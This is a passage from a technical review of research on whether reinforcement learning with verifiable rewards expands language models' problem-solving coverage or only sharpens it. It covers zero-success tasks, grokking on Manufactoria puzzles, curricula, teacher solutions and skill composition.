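| Minerva | 11.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 256 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |

These comparisons lack a paired test like Yang's, but coverage fell by 16 of 500 problems on MATH500 and by more percentage points on Minerva. A 7-billion-parameter model can apparently lose coverage too. Yang's two models started from a base model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while this one did not, so the starting model may matter more than the number of parameters.

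SELF trains only on problems that the model fails when it always picks the most likely next token. The usual KL penalty does little to stop a model from losing rare outputs, so SELF replaces it with one that penalizes the model for giving low probability to outputs the base model produces. On this 7-billion-parameter model, SELF beat the base model on all four benchmarks, both at pass@1 and at large k. The smaller models improved less consistently, and some individual problems may still have become harder. Still, pass@1 can apparently improve without reducing coverage, at least within the number of attempts Nguyen and colleagues tested.

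## Tasks the base model never solves in any sample

Tasks that the base model fails in every attempt are the hardest test for reinforcement learning, because a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no learning signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls such problems "zero-hit".

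More elaborate algorithms don't necessarily help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a task that the starting model never solved, and none received a reward. Two of the four give credit for individual steps. They score a partial solution by having the model finish it several times and counting the successes, so every partial solution scores zero when no attempt succeeds. These two methods still failed after about five times as much training as the others. All four methods worked when the model started with a success rate of about 20 percent.

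Training on a task the base model never solves requires a reward that scores better failed attempts higher than worse ones, or another way to produce the first successes. Researchers have tried giving partial credit, training on related problems first, and supplying a few worked solutions.

### Programs for a robot factory

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based the main experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They replaced the game's drawings with a small programming language. Its two kinds of instruction are pullers, which remove a color from the front of the tape and route the robot according to that color, and painters, which add a color to the end.

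Sun and colleagues generated 14 families of puzzles and concentrated on one called HAS, which had 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Each problem requires a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given string of colors, such as blue, red, red, red. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction tuning. The prompt explained the whole programming language and gave one example program. The base model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each ("pass@K=0").

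They argue that the puzzles are new to the model, but they did not search its training data. They say that solutions to the original game survived only as images on old websites, and that they invented the language and the puzzle families themselves. They also say that the two kinds of instruction require unusual strategies. The language is almost certainly new, but the strategy for HAS is not. Finding a short string inside a longer one is a textbook problem, and the standard solution is a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the short string it has matched.

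Sun and colleagues print a failed attempt in which the base model already outlines a finite-state machine for BRRR and lists suitable states. But its program rejects the robot at the first color that doesn't fit, so it could accept only tapes that begin with BRRR. The attempt also includes the false claim that the program accepts BBRRR, which it rejects at the second B. After training, the model's program handles a mismatch by returning to an earlier state and reading on. In this example, training corrected a specific error in a plan that the base model could already write.

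### Partial credit, a long plateau and a sudden rise

Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress on HAS. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program according to the share of tests it passed. If 16 attempts at a problem pass different numbers of tests, their rewards differ and GRPO can learn from them. The partial scores rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passing every test. One likely reason is that a bad program can earn a lot of partial credit. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

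The researchers therefore used partial credit only as a warm-up and then returned to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1 percent. Then it rose abruptly, and the final model solved essentially all the test problems. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for the sudden generalization that some networks show long after they seem to have stopped improving.

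The rarity of successes helps explain the long plateau. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, that gives about one success every 13 steps. The rise may also have been less abrupt than it looks, because a hundredfold improvement from 0.01 to 1 percent is almost invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100.

The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS and with the original model on REGEX, a family of pattern-matching puzzles. Performance on REGEX collapsed when training continued. Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. Reusing successful programs from earlier steps made the rise come sooner but slowed the final improvement. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the rise come sooner, but training became less stable and the model often repeated its wrong program.

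Partial credit did not work on PREPEND, a harder family in which the program must put colors at the front of the tape. Partial scores rose slightly, but the rate of complete success stayed at zero. Painters add colors only at the back, so a program has to write the new colors there and then move the entire original tape behind them. If a program doesn't already use this method, there may be no small improvement that leads toward it.

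### How far the skill transfers

The HAS test problems use strings that did not appear in training, so the model learned a method for the whole family. To test broader transfer, Sun and colleagues switched to a task in which the model writes a program to predict the positions of objects bouncing inside polygons. They trained the model on 6,000 basic problems from six families, covering features such as gravity and rotating containers. The base model sometimes solved these problems, so training could use the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70 percent near step 200.

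| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, same families | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Special periodic motion | Near zero |

The base model had almost never solved the combined problems, so that result is a large gain. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to the structure of the programs, since code for a rotating container can be merged with code for a moving one. Training did not help with the periodic problems, which require noticing that special starting conditions make the motion repeat. The base model had some successes here, so these figures don't measure how far a skill transfers when the base model starts with none.

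### How many successes a run needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rare behavior must succeed during training before the model learns it. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. They had written all the games, so they could control how often the models saw the behavior before reinforcement learning was supposed to teach it.

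In one of these games, the player has a key and a hammer and must open a locked chest. The key normally works 80 percent of the time and the hammer never does. In 5 percent of cases the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. Every failure looks the same. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

π = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k),

or 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. If only one try remains, the key works with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds about 0.44. The best player tries the key twice and then switches.

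Reinforcement learning improved the models' timing when the training games often showed this switch. For a rule that changes 5 percent of the time, training lowered the probability of choosing the hammer after one failure from 22 to 10 percent and raised the probability of choosing it after two failures from 56 to 77 percent.

The researchers then made the switch rarer in the training games, from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures down to 1 in 23,000. Each reinforcement learning run had 102,400 attempts. Nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch at 1 in 23, but none of 90 runs did at 1 in 232 or rarer. Training reduced the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding successes with the key.

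The games had nine test rules of this kind, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine, 53 learned it on all of them, and only 19 fell in between. The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one successful switch. If an attempt in group i has probability q_i of switching and winning, and each group has N attempts, the expected number of such groups is

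Σ (1 − (1 − q_i)^N),

summed over all groups in the run. About 35 successful groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch. With 10 the chance was about one in ten, and with 80 it was about nine in ten.

This count explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. Suppose the lock has changed in 5 percent of problems and the model switches successfully in 2 percent of its attempts at those. A run of 102,400 attempts contains about 102 successful switches, whatever the group size. With groups of four, these fall in about 99 groups. With groups of 256, the run has only 400 groups, of which 20 involve a changed lock, so at most 20 groups can contain a successful switch. In the actual experiment, nine of ten runs with groups of four learned the switch, compared with one of ten with groups of 256.

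A behavior that seems undiscoverable may need a longer run. At 1 in 232, the switch that no run had learned appeared in 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times as many attempts, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. Restarting from the base model made success less likely because it discarded the progress a run had made before its first visible improvement. Near the threshold, runs with the same settings could either succeed or fail, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a task can't be learned.

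Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning sharpens existing habits below the threshold and discovers new actions above it. "Discovers" overstates most of their results, since the training games contained the switch and the base model gave it a small probability that the researchers could calculate. One run comes closer to showing new behavior. The model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned from the other rules to change tools after repeated failure.

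The figure of 35 applies only to this game and training setup. The count of successful groups remained the best predictor when the researchers changed the settings in twelve ways, but the threshold moved. Lower learning rates, for example, required two to three times as many successful groups. The models had at most 85 million parameters and a tiny artificial vocabulary. The researchers tested only GRPO and its variants. They also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it could not play whole games reliably enough to be trained.

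### Why mixed difficulty can produce plateaus and jumps

Successes on easier problems can also make harder ones solvable. Huang, Wen and colleagues analyzed this mathematically for a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026). Each problem gives a starting state and L operations to apply in order, and the model earns a reward only if the final state is correct. The model can already perform each operation, but it has to learn which one comes next.

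Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. It works roughly as the model's reliability on a single step. Apart from lucky guesses, the model solves a problem with probability of about Δ^L, and the strength of the training signal from problems of length L is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ).

The first factor is tiny when the model rarely completes a problem, and the second is tiny when it hardly ever makes a mistake. The table shows Δ^L for three lengths:

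| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 3 × 10^−14 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

At Δ = 0.5, training on 45-step problems alone would teach the model almost nothing. Training on 5-step problems makes each step more reliable, and by Δ = 0.9 the model solves nearly 1 percent of the 45-step problems. The table simplifies the theory by using the same Δ for every length. In the full analysis, Δ is lower on longer problems because more operations compete for the model's attention.

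If the training set contains many intermediate lengths, problems of each length begin to provide a signal while the model is still improving on the previous length. If the gaps are large, the model has almost mastered the short problems before the long ones yield any reward. The short problems then provide very little signal, because 1 − Δ is close to zero, and reliability improves slowly. Performance plateaus for a long time, then rises rapidly once the long problems become solvable. Huang and colleagues prove that both patterns occur in their simplified model.

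The researchers also tested the idea on multiplication with Qwen models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached over 90 percent accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers, but it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained only on 5-digit numbers. When the training mix had small gaps between lengths, such as every length from 3 to 9 digits, the model learned the lengths one after another. With large gaps, such as only 3, 6 and 9 digits, it spent a long time on a plateau, and its accuracy on the longest numbers never left zero. This confirms the plateau but not the jump for the hardest problems. Accuracy was measured on one answer per problem, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, so a score of zero does not mean that repeated sampling would never succeed.

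This theory could explain part of the sudden rise on HAS. The color strings differ in length, and success on short strings may have made longer ones easier, although testing this would require results for each length. The theory assumes that the model can already perform each single step, so it does not explain how a model learns an operation it lacks. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that real problems differ in more than length.

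### Worked solutions from a teacher model

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a more direct remedy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed for its first success. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the current model solved only after many attempts or not at all. The researchers trained the model on these solutions, then ran GRPO on problems within a selected range of difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times for each of five base models.

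On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. The largest k was 256. The researchers also counted the problems that each model failed in all 256 attempts. The losses below follow from their other figures:

| Base model | Unsolved before | Gained | Lost | Unsolved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 | 38 |
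| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 | 128 |
| Total | 538 | 226 | 38 | 350 |

Gains outnumber losses by about six to one, whereas Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains for most RLVR models. But these counts do not always match the paper's pass@256 scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count shows 86 problems that the base model left unsolved, but the pass@256 score implies 53.

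Some of the base models also score suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues relied on to judge other models' reasoning, solves only 15 percent of MATH500 on the first attempt here. A slightly smaller distilled model averaged 69 percent on five mathematics benchmarks in Wu and colleagues' tests. Many of the base model's answers may have run past a length limit or lacked a readable final answer. The teacher's solutions were all supposed to end with an answer in the required format, so some of the gains may come from learning to complete an answer in that format.

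### Whether the designers supplied the answer

A skeptic can reply that with partial credit and curricula, the model finds only what its designers have already given it. This objection is strong against Cai and colleagues, whose teacher model wrote between 60 and 103 complete solutions for each base model over the three rounds. The test problems were different, so the models must have learned something general, but it may have come from the teacher. Cai and colleagues report no comparison with models trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning did more than make the teacher's methods more reliable.

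The objection is much weaker against the warm-up on HAS. Sun and colleagues supplied a description of the language and a set of tests for each problem, but no working programs. The all-or-nothing reward used the same tests, and partial credit only showed how many of them a program passed. Partial credit alone produced almost no complete solutions. The success rate rose sharply later, when only complete solutions earned a reward, so the working programs came from the model's own attempts.

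The tests provided information that the model could not have produced itself. By contrast, the step-level methods in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* were meant to extract partial credit from the model's own failed continuations, but extracted none.

A curriculum can also carry information through the choice of intermediate tasks. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. Training on REGEX, in which programs match color patterns, led to near-complete success on HAS, but training on COMPR, in which programs compare binary numbers, did not. Neither family contained solutions to HAS, but a designer who picks REGEX is using knowledge about which skill the model will need.

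The experiments therefore support the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model reliable at a task it never solved in testing, provided that some signal other than complete success guides training at the start. A useful signal is often easy to get in programming, because tests already exist. It is harder to get in mathematics, where grading intermediate steps is expensive, and on tasks like PREPEND, where better partial scores do not lead to a solution.

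### What zero successes can prove

By the rule of three, the base model's success rate on any one HAS problem could still be as high as about 2 percent, but its failure on all 100 test problems gives a much tighter bound on its average success rate. If the model made 128 attempts at each problem, it failed all 12,800, which puts that average below about 0.023 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The base model's success rate may not be zero. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail all 12,800 attempts 28 percent of the time. Raising that rate to 99 percent would multiply the odds of success by about a million. The idealized reweighting formula allows an increase that large if the penalty is weak enough. The HAS result counts as expansion, but it doesn't prove that the solutions had zero probability before training.

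The base model's zero success rate also applies only to the prompt used. The model was given one example program in a language new to it, and adding several solved puzzles to the prompt might have produced occasional successes. Asking for the same finite-state machine in Python would show whether the model lacked the method or only struggled to express it in the new language. Sun and colleagues report neither test.

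Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided the problem of unseen successes because switching tools consists of a few known actions. They calculated the probabilities of those actions directly from the model, so they could detect a switch as unlikely as 1 in 100,000 even if it never appeared in a sample. This calculation is not feasible for HAS, where a correct program can take a vast number of forms and each can follow a different chain of reasoning.

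## Reinforcement learning that combines skills the base model already has

A base model that never produces a complete solution may still be able to carry out every step in it. This suggests a middle position in the debate, that reinforcement learning teaches a model few new steps but can teach it combinations of steps that the base model doesn't produce. Ordinary mathematics is a poor place to test this because nobody knows which steps and combinations appeared in a model's pretraining data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from artificial tasks in which the researchers choose the steps.

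### Composing invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) assembled 25 functions that transform a string of letters. For example, one removes the vowels, and another appends the string in reverse. Applying the first and then the second turns "table" into "tbl" and then "tbllbt". The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't guess from the name what a function does.

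Yuan and colleagues first taught the single functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model each function's code, asked what the function would output for random strings, and kept the correct responses. They then removed the code from the prompts and trained the model on about 116,000 of these responses, so that it had to remember what each named function did. Training a model on its own correct responses is called rejection fine-tuning.

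The resulting model served as the base model for a second stage, in which the code stayed hidden. Some runs practiced single functions and others practiced pairs, such as func_2 applied to the output of func_16. The training pairs used one part of the 25 functions and the test problems used the rest, so the model never practiced combining the functions on which it was tested. Accuracy on the test problems, in percent, was:

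| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1 to about 15 percent, although the model had never trained on combinations of more than two.

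The model trained on single functions got about 90 percent of single-function problems right. If it could apply two functions in a row as reliably as one, it would solve about 81 percent of the pairs. It solved fewer than 25 percent, which suggests that it had trouble combining functions. Yuan and colleagues found further evidence of this when they had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, sort responses to three-function problems by type of error. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the combination, often by working out only one function, and over a third misread the order of nesting. After the training on pairs, no response ignored the combination, and most remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

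Some of this carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. A model that had learned the string functions and basic Countdown skills through fine-tuning solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. With no reinforcement learning on Countdown, reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and a mixture of single functions and pairs raised it to 35 percent. A model with the same string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model can transfer its ability to combine skills only to tasks whose basic skills it already has.

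They also compared pass@k with up to about a thousand attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the base model nearly caught up with the model trained on single functions and pairs, much as in the studies of ordinary benchmarks. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points on the first attempt to about 25 points at the largest k. They call this clear evidence of a new skill, but reweighting very rare successes could also produce a lead that grows with k.

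It is also unclear whether the model lacked the ability to compose functions at the start. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost certainly seen a lot of code with nested function calls, and 116,000 examples with one function each may have taught it to expect only one. Reinforcement learning on pairs might then have undone that expectation rather than taught it a new skill. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise a related objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They argue that in a large pretrained model, it is hard to distinguish learning to compose from amplifying patterns of composition learned in pretraining.

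### When the training problems contain no combinations

Training a model on skills separately usually isn't enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 programs that generate math problems, each built around one method, and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems per experiment. In one set of experiments, the model practiced two skills separately and was then tested on problems that need both. For example, it practiced finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, and was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training often raised accuracy on the single skills above 69 percent. Accuracy on the combined problems rose by a few points in most cases, but did not rise in the polynomial example. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points.

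In another set, a familiar method solves the training problems, but the test problems require a different idea. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a solver can do by going through the cases with three, two or one c. The corresponding test problem is to count the words of length n, given n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases is now very laborious, but a solver can count all 3^n words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter.

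Accuracy on problems meant to require an unfamiliar strategy stayed near zero in most settings, and often at exactly zero. The only notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the familiar method still solved. In the matrix-rank setting, the base model solved 70 percent of the test problems before training. Training raised accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on the test problems by 30 points. These are accuracies, not pass@k scores, so the unfamiliar strategies may still have appeared occasionally over many attempts.

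Yuan and colleagues suggest that *OMEGA* found so little composition because its training problems never required any. Later work mostly supports them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model. These models could already solve many of the chains, so the gain is in reliability. In September, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) described the same asymmetry, in which training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough for the combinations.

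Training on combined problems doesn't always work either. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment with chains of algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped greatly if earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but didn't help at all otherwise, even though the model could solve the individual problems. According to the paper, this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

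The difficulty of the training problems may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, and their base model must have solved some, since rejection fine-tuning on pairs needs correct attempts to imitate. *Select and Improve* trained its model directly on longer chains. If the model never completed one, there would have been no correct attempts to reinforce.

### Which combinations a model learns first

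Countdown also lets researchers see which combinations a model learns, because every solution is an arithmetic expression that forms a tree. Each operation joins two branches, and each branch is a number or a smaller expression. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. They treated expressions that differ only trivially, such as A + B and B + A, as the same pattern. They spread the training puzzles evenly over the patterns, because the usual method of generating puzzles produces mostly additions.

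Within 32 attempts, the trained models solved 68 to 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 percent of six-number puzzles. To test new combinations separately from longer ones, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern that extends it. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, first the three-number version and then its extensions.

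The base model could already write expressions of the form A/B + C, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Training therefore mainly added the ability to tell when the pattern fits. This makes it a useful case for studying whether reinforcement learning creates new behavior or reweights what the base model already does.

Park and colleagues then compared patterns of the same length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among those in which the model used a four-number pattern with a division at the top of the tree:

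| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ÷ one | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Two ÷ two | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| One ÷ three | 61 | 76 | 80 |

The balanced patterns were easiest, and the models learned them first. Those with one number before the division and three after it were hardest. A well-known example is making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, which is solved by 8/(3 − 8/3). A model that writes from left to right has to commit to "8 divided by" before writing the part that equals 1/3. Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck, and it shrinks in larger models. When the top-level operation was subtraction, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with three numbers on the right than with three on the left.

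When the researchers trained a model by supervised fine-tuning, it learned the patterns in a different order, which suggests that the order depends on reinforcement learning as well as on the puzzles. They also looked for the bottleneck in formal proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. Proofs with most of the work in the second part made up 35 percent of its supervised training data but only 29 percent of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. This comparison is weak because it compares the trained model with a dataset, not with the model before reinforcement learning. If the effect is real, reinforcement learning makes some kinds of combination rarer while making others reliable.

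### Merged steps that pretraining never showed

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about pretraining by training a small model from scratch. They invented a grammar in which each of 20 letters can expand into certain short strings, such as b into dff, and each of these strings can contract back into its letter. They pretrained the model on random chains of expansions and contractions, one at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to contract a long string into a single target letter.

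Answers were limited to 256 tokens. The shortest step-by-step solution fits within this limit at difficulty 1 but exceeds it by one step at difficulty 2, two steps at difficulty 3, and more at difficulties 4 and 5. To solve the harder problems, a model usually has to merge steps. For example, if ae contracts into c and bc contracts into a, then bae becomes bc and then a in two ordinary steps, or becomes a in one merged step. The pretraining data contained no merged steps.

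With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. It failed all 32,768 attempts at the 32 hardest problems, which puts its average success rate on those problems below about 0.009 percent. After reinforcement learning on difficulties 1 to 3, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

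Because the grammar is known, a program can check every step the model writes. Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of ordinary contractions. Valid merged steps became more common after about 5,000 updates, and by about 12,500 updates they outnumbered ordinary contractions. By the end of training, most merged steps were ones the model had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts and no longer had to find a new one for each problem.

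Rejection fine-tuning also produced merged steps, but many were invalid. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a solution could succeed despite a false step, and rejection fine-tuning then copied the false step along with the rest. GRPO has some protection against this because it also learns from failures. Take a group of G attempts with n successes, and suppose that a certain step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Up to a common factor, each success has an advantage of 1 − n/G and each failure one of −n/G. The total push on the step is therefore proportional to

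k₊(1 − n/G) − k₋(n/G),

which is positive only when the step is more common among successes than among failures. In a group of eight with two successes, a false step that appears in one success and five failures gets 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5, so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning sees only the two successes and makes it more likely.

The token limit exaggerates the result. A base model with a longer limit might solve the same problems one step at a time. If so, training taught it a shorter procedure for problems it could already solve with more tokens. The shorter procedure was still absent from the pretraining data, and the base model almost never used it successfully.

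Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the gates unfamiliar symbols and fine-tuned the model on examples that remove one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits that needed merged steps, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, and every success used a valid merged step. One of these steps simplifies "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, since Y exclusive-or Y is always false. No training example had demonstrated or required this step, but the model applied it correctly to seven of nine circuits. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included this identity in ordinary notation, so reinforcement learning may have connected the new symbols to logic the model had already learned.

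### What pretraining has to supply

A base model that has seen the individual steps doesn't always learn to combine them during reinforcement learning. In the grammar experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often contractions followed one another in the pretraining data. Models that had seen longer runs of contractions developed merged steps earlier and used them more. A model pretrained on data with the same overall share of contractions but fewer runs developed few merged steps, much like models that had seen far fewer contractions. Reinforcement learning apparently needed runs of contractions to compress into merged steps.

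Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied both the pretraining data and the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that need 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct, which rules out most lucky guesses.

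On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. The base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise. On longer problems, training on those with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, including on test problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model scored almost zero. Zhang and colleagues call 11 to 14 operations the model's "edge of competence", since the base model fails most attempts in this range but succeeds in some. They recommend training on problems that the current model fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

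A second experiment varied how often one setting for word problems appeared in the pretraining data. During pretraining, the model saw problems in a first setting, such as animals in a zoo, at every length up to 20 operations. It saw problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school, only with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all lengths. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in that setting. At 1 percent it did, even with 20 operations. Although 1 percent is a small share, it amounts to 100 million tokens if Zhang and colleagues measured it in tokens.

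Training between pretraining and reinforcement learning may also affect the outcome. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarizes an experiment from *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) that applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. In Qu's account, this could improve both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended only to sharpen the model's outputs. The trillion-parameter Ring-Zero run also started from a purely pretrained model and gained coverage. But several of the models that lost coverage in Yue and colleagues' study had also started without supervised fine-tuning, so skipping it doesn't guarantee a gain.

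### Predicting the gain before training

Qu tries to turn these conditions into a forecast based on two measurements of the base model. The first, full-solution support, is its pass@k at the largest feasible k. The second, primitive coverage, is its success rate on the hardest single step when the prompt supplies the state reached so far and names the operation to perform. If both are high, reinforcement learning should mainly amplify what the model already does. If the model can perform each step but rarely completes a solution, it has trouble combining the steps. If it can't perform some of the steps, it probably needs other training before reinforcement learning.

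Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 91234 into 12349 and then into 42349. Each test problem calls for two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu prepared three small models in six ways, by teaching them F alone or both operations and then adding 0, 100 or 300 worked combinations. Each version then received the same GRPO training. The table shows pass@64 on 150 test problems before and after GRPO, in percent:

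| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

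Full-solution support correctly predicts whether a version improves in 17 of the 18 cases. All nine versions with some success before training improved, and eight of the nine with none did not. Support predicts the size of the gain less well. For example, the version of Qwen2.5 that started at 9.3 percent ended higher than the version of Qwen3 that started at 18.0 percent.

Gemma is the exception, because it knew F and G, solved no test problem before training and still reached 50 percent. Qu later found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts per problem. If it solved each of the six once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, there is a 64 percent chance that all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail, so it is not surprising that Gemma solved none of them before training.

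Primitive coverage was a worse predictor of gains from reinforcement learning. All three models that had learned F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, yet two of them gained nothing. The three models that had learned F and then seen 300 combinations failed almost every separate test of G, yet all of them improved because they could use G inside a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage improves a forecast based on full-solution support. Knowing both operations did help at an earlier stage. With 100 worked combinations, every model that knew both began to solve test problems, while no model that knew only F did.

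### Parts and whole outputs

A new combination of existing skills can correctly be described as either new behavior or reweighting, depending on whether one counts whole outputs or their parts. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right with probability 0.5 if the earlier ones are right. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.95, the model completes the solution in 36 percent of attempts. At the level of steps, this is sharpening, since training less than doubled the frequency of steps that the base model already took half the time. But it is expansion at the level of whole solutions, because even 8,192 samples from the base model would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including this one.

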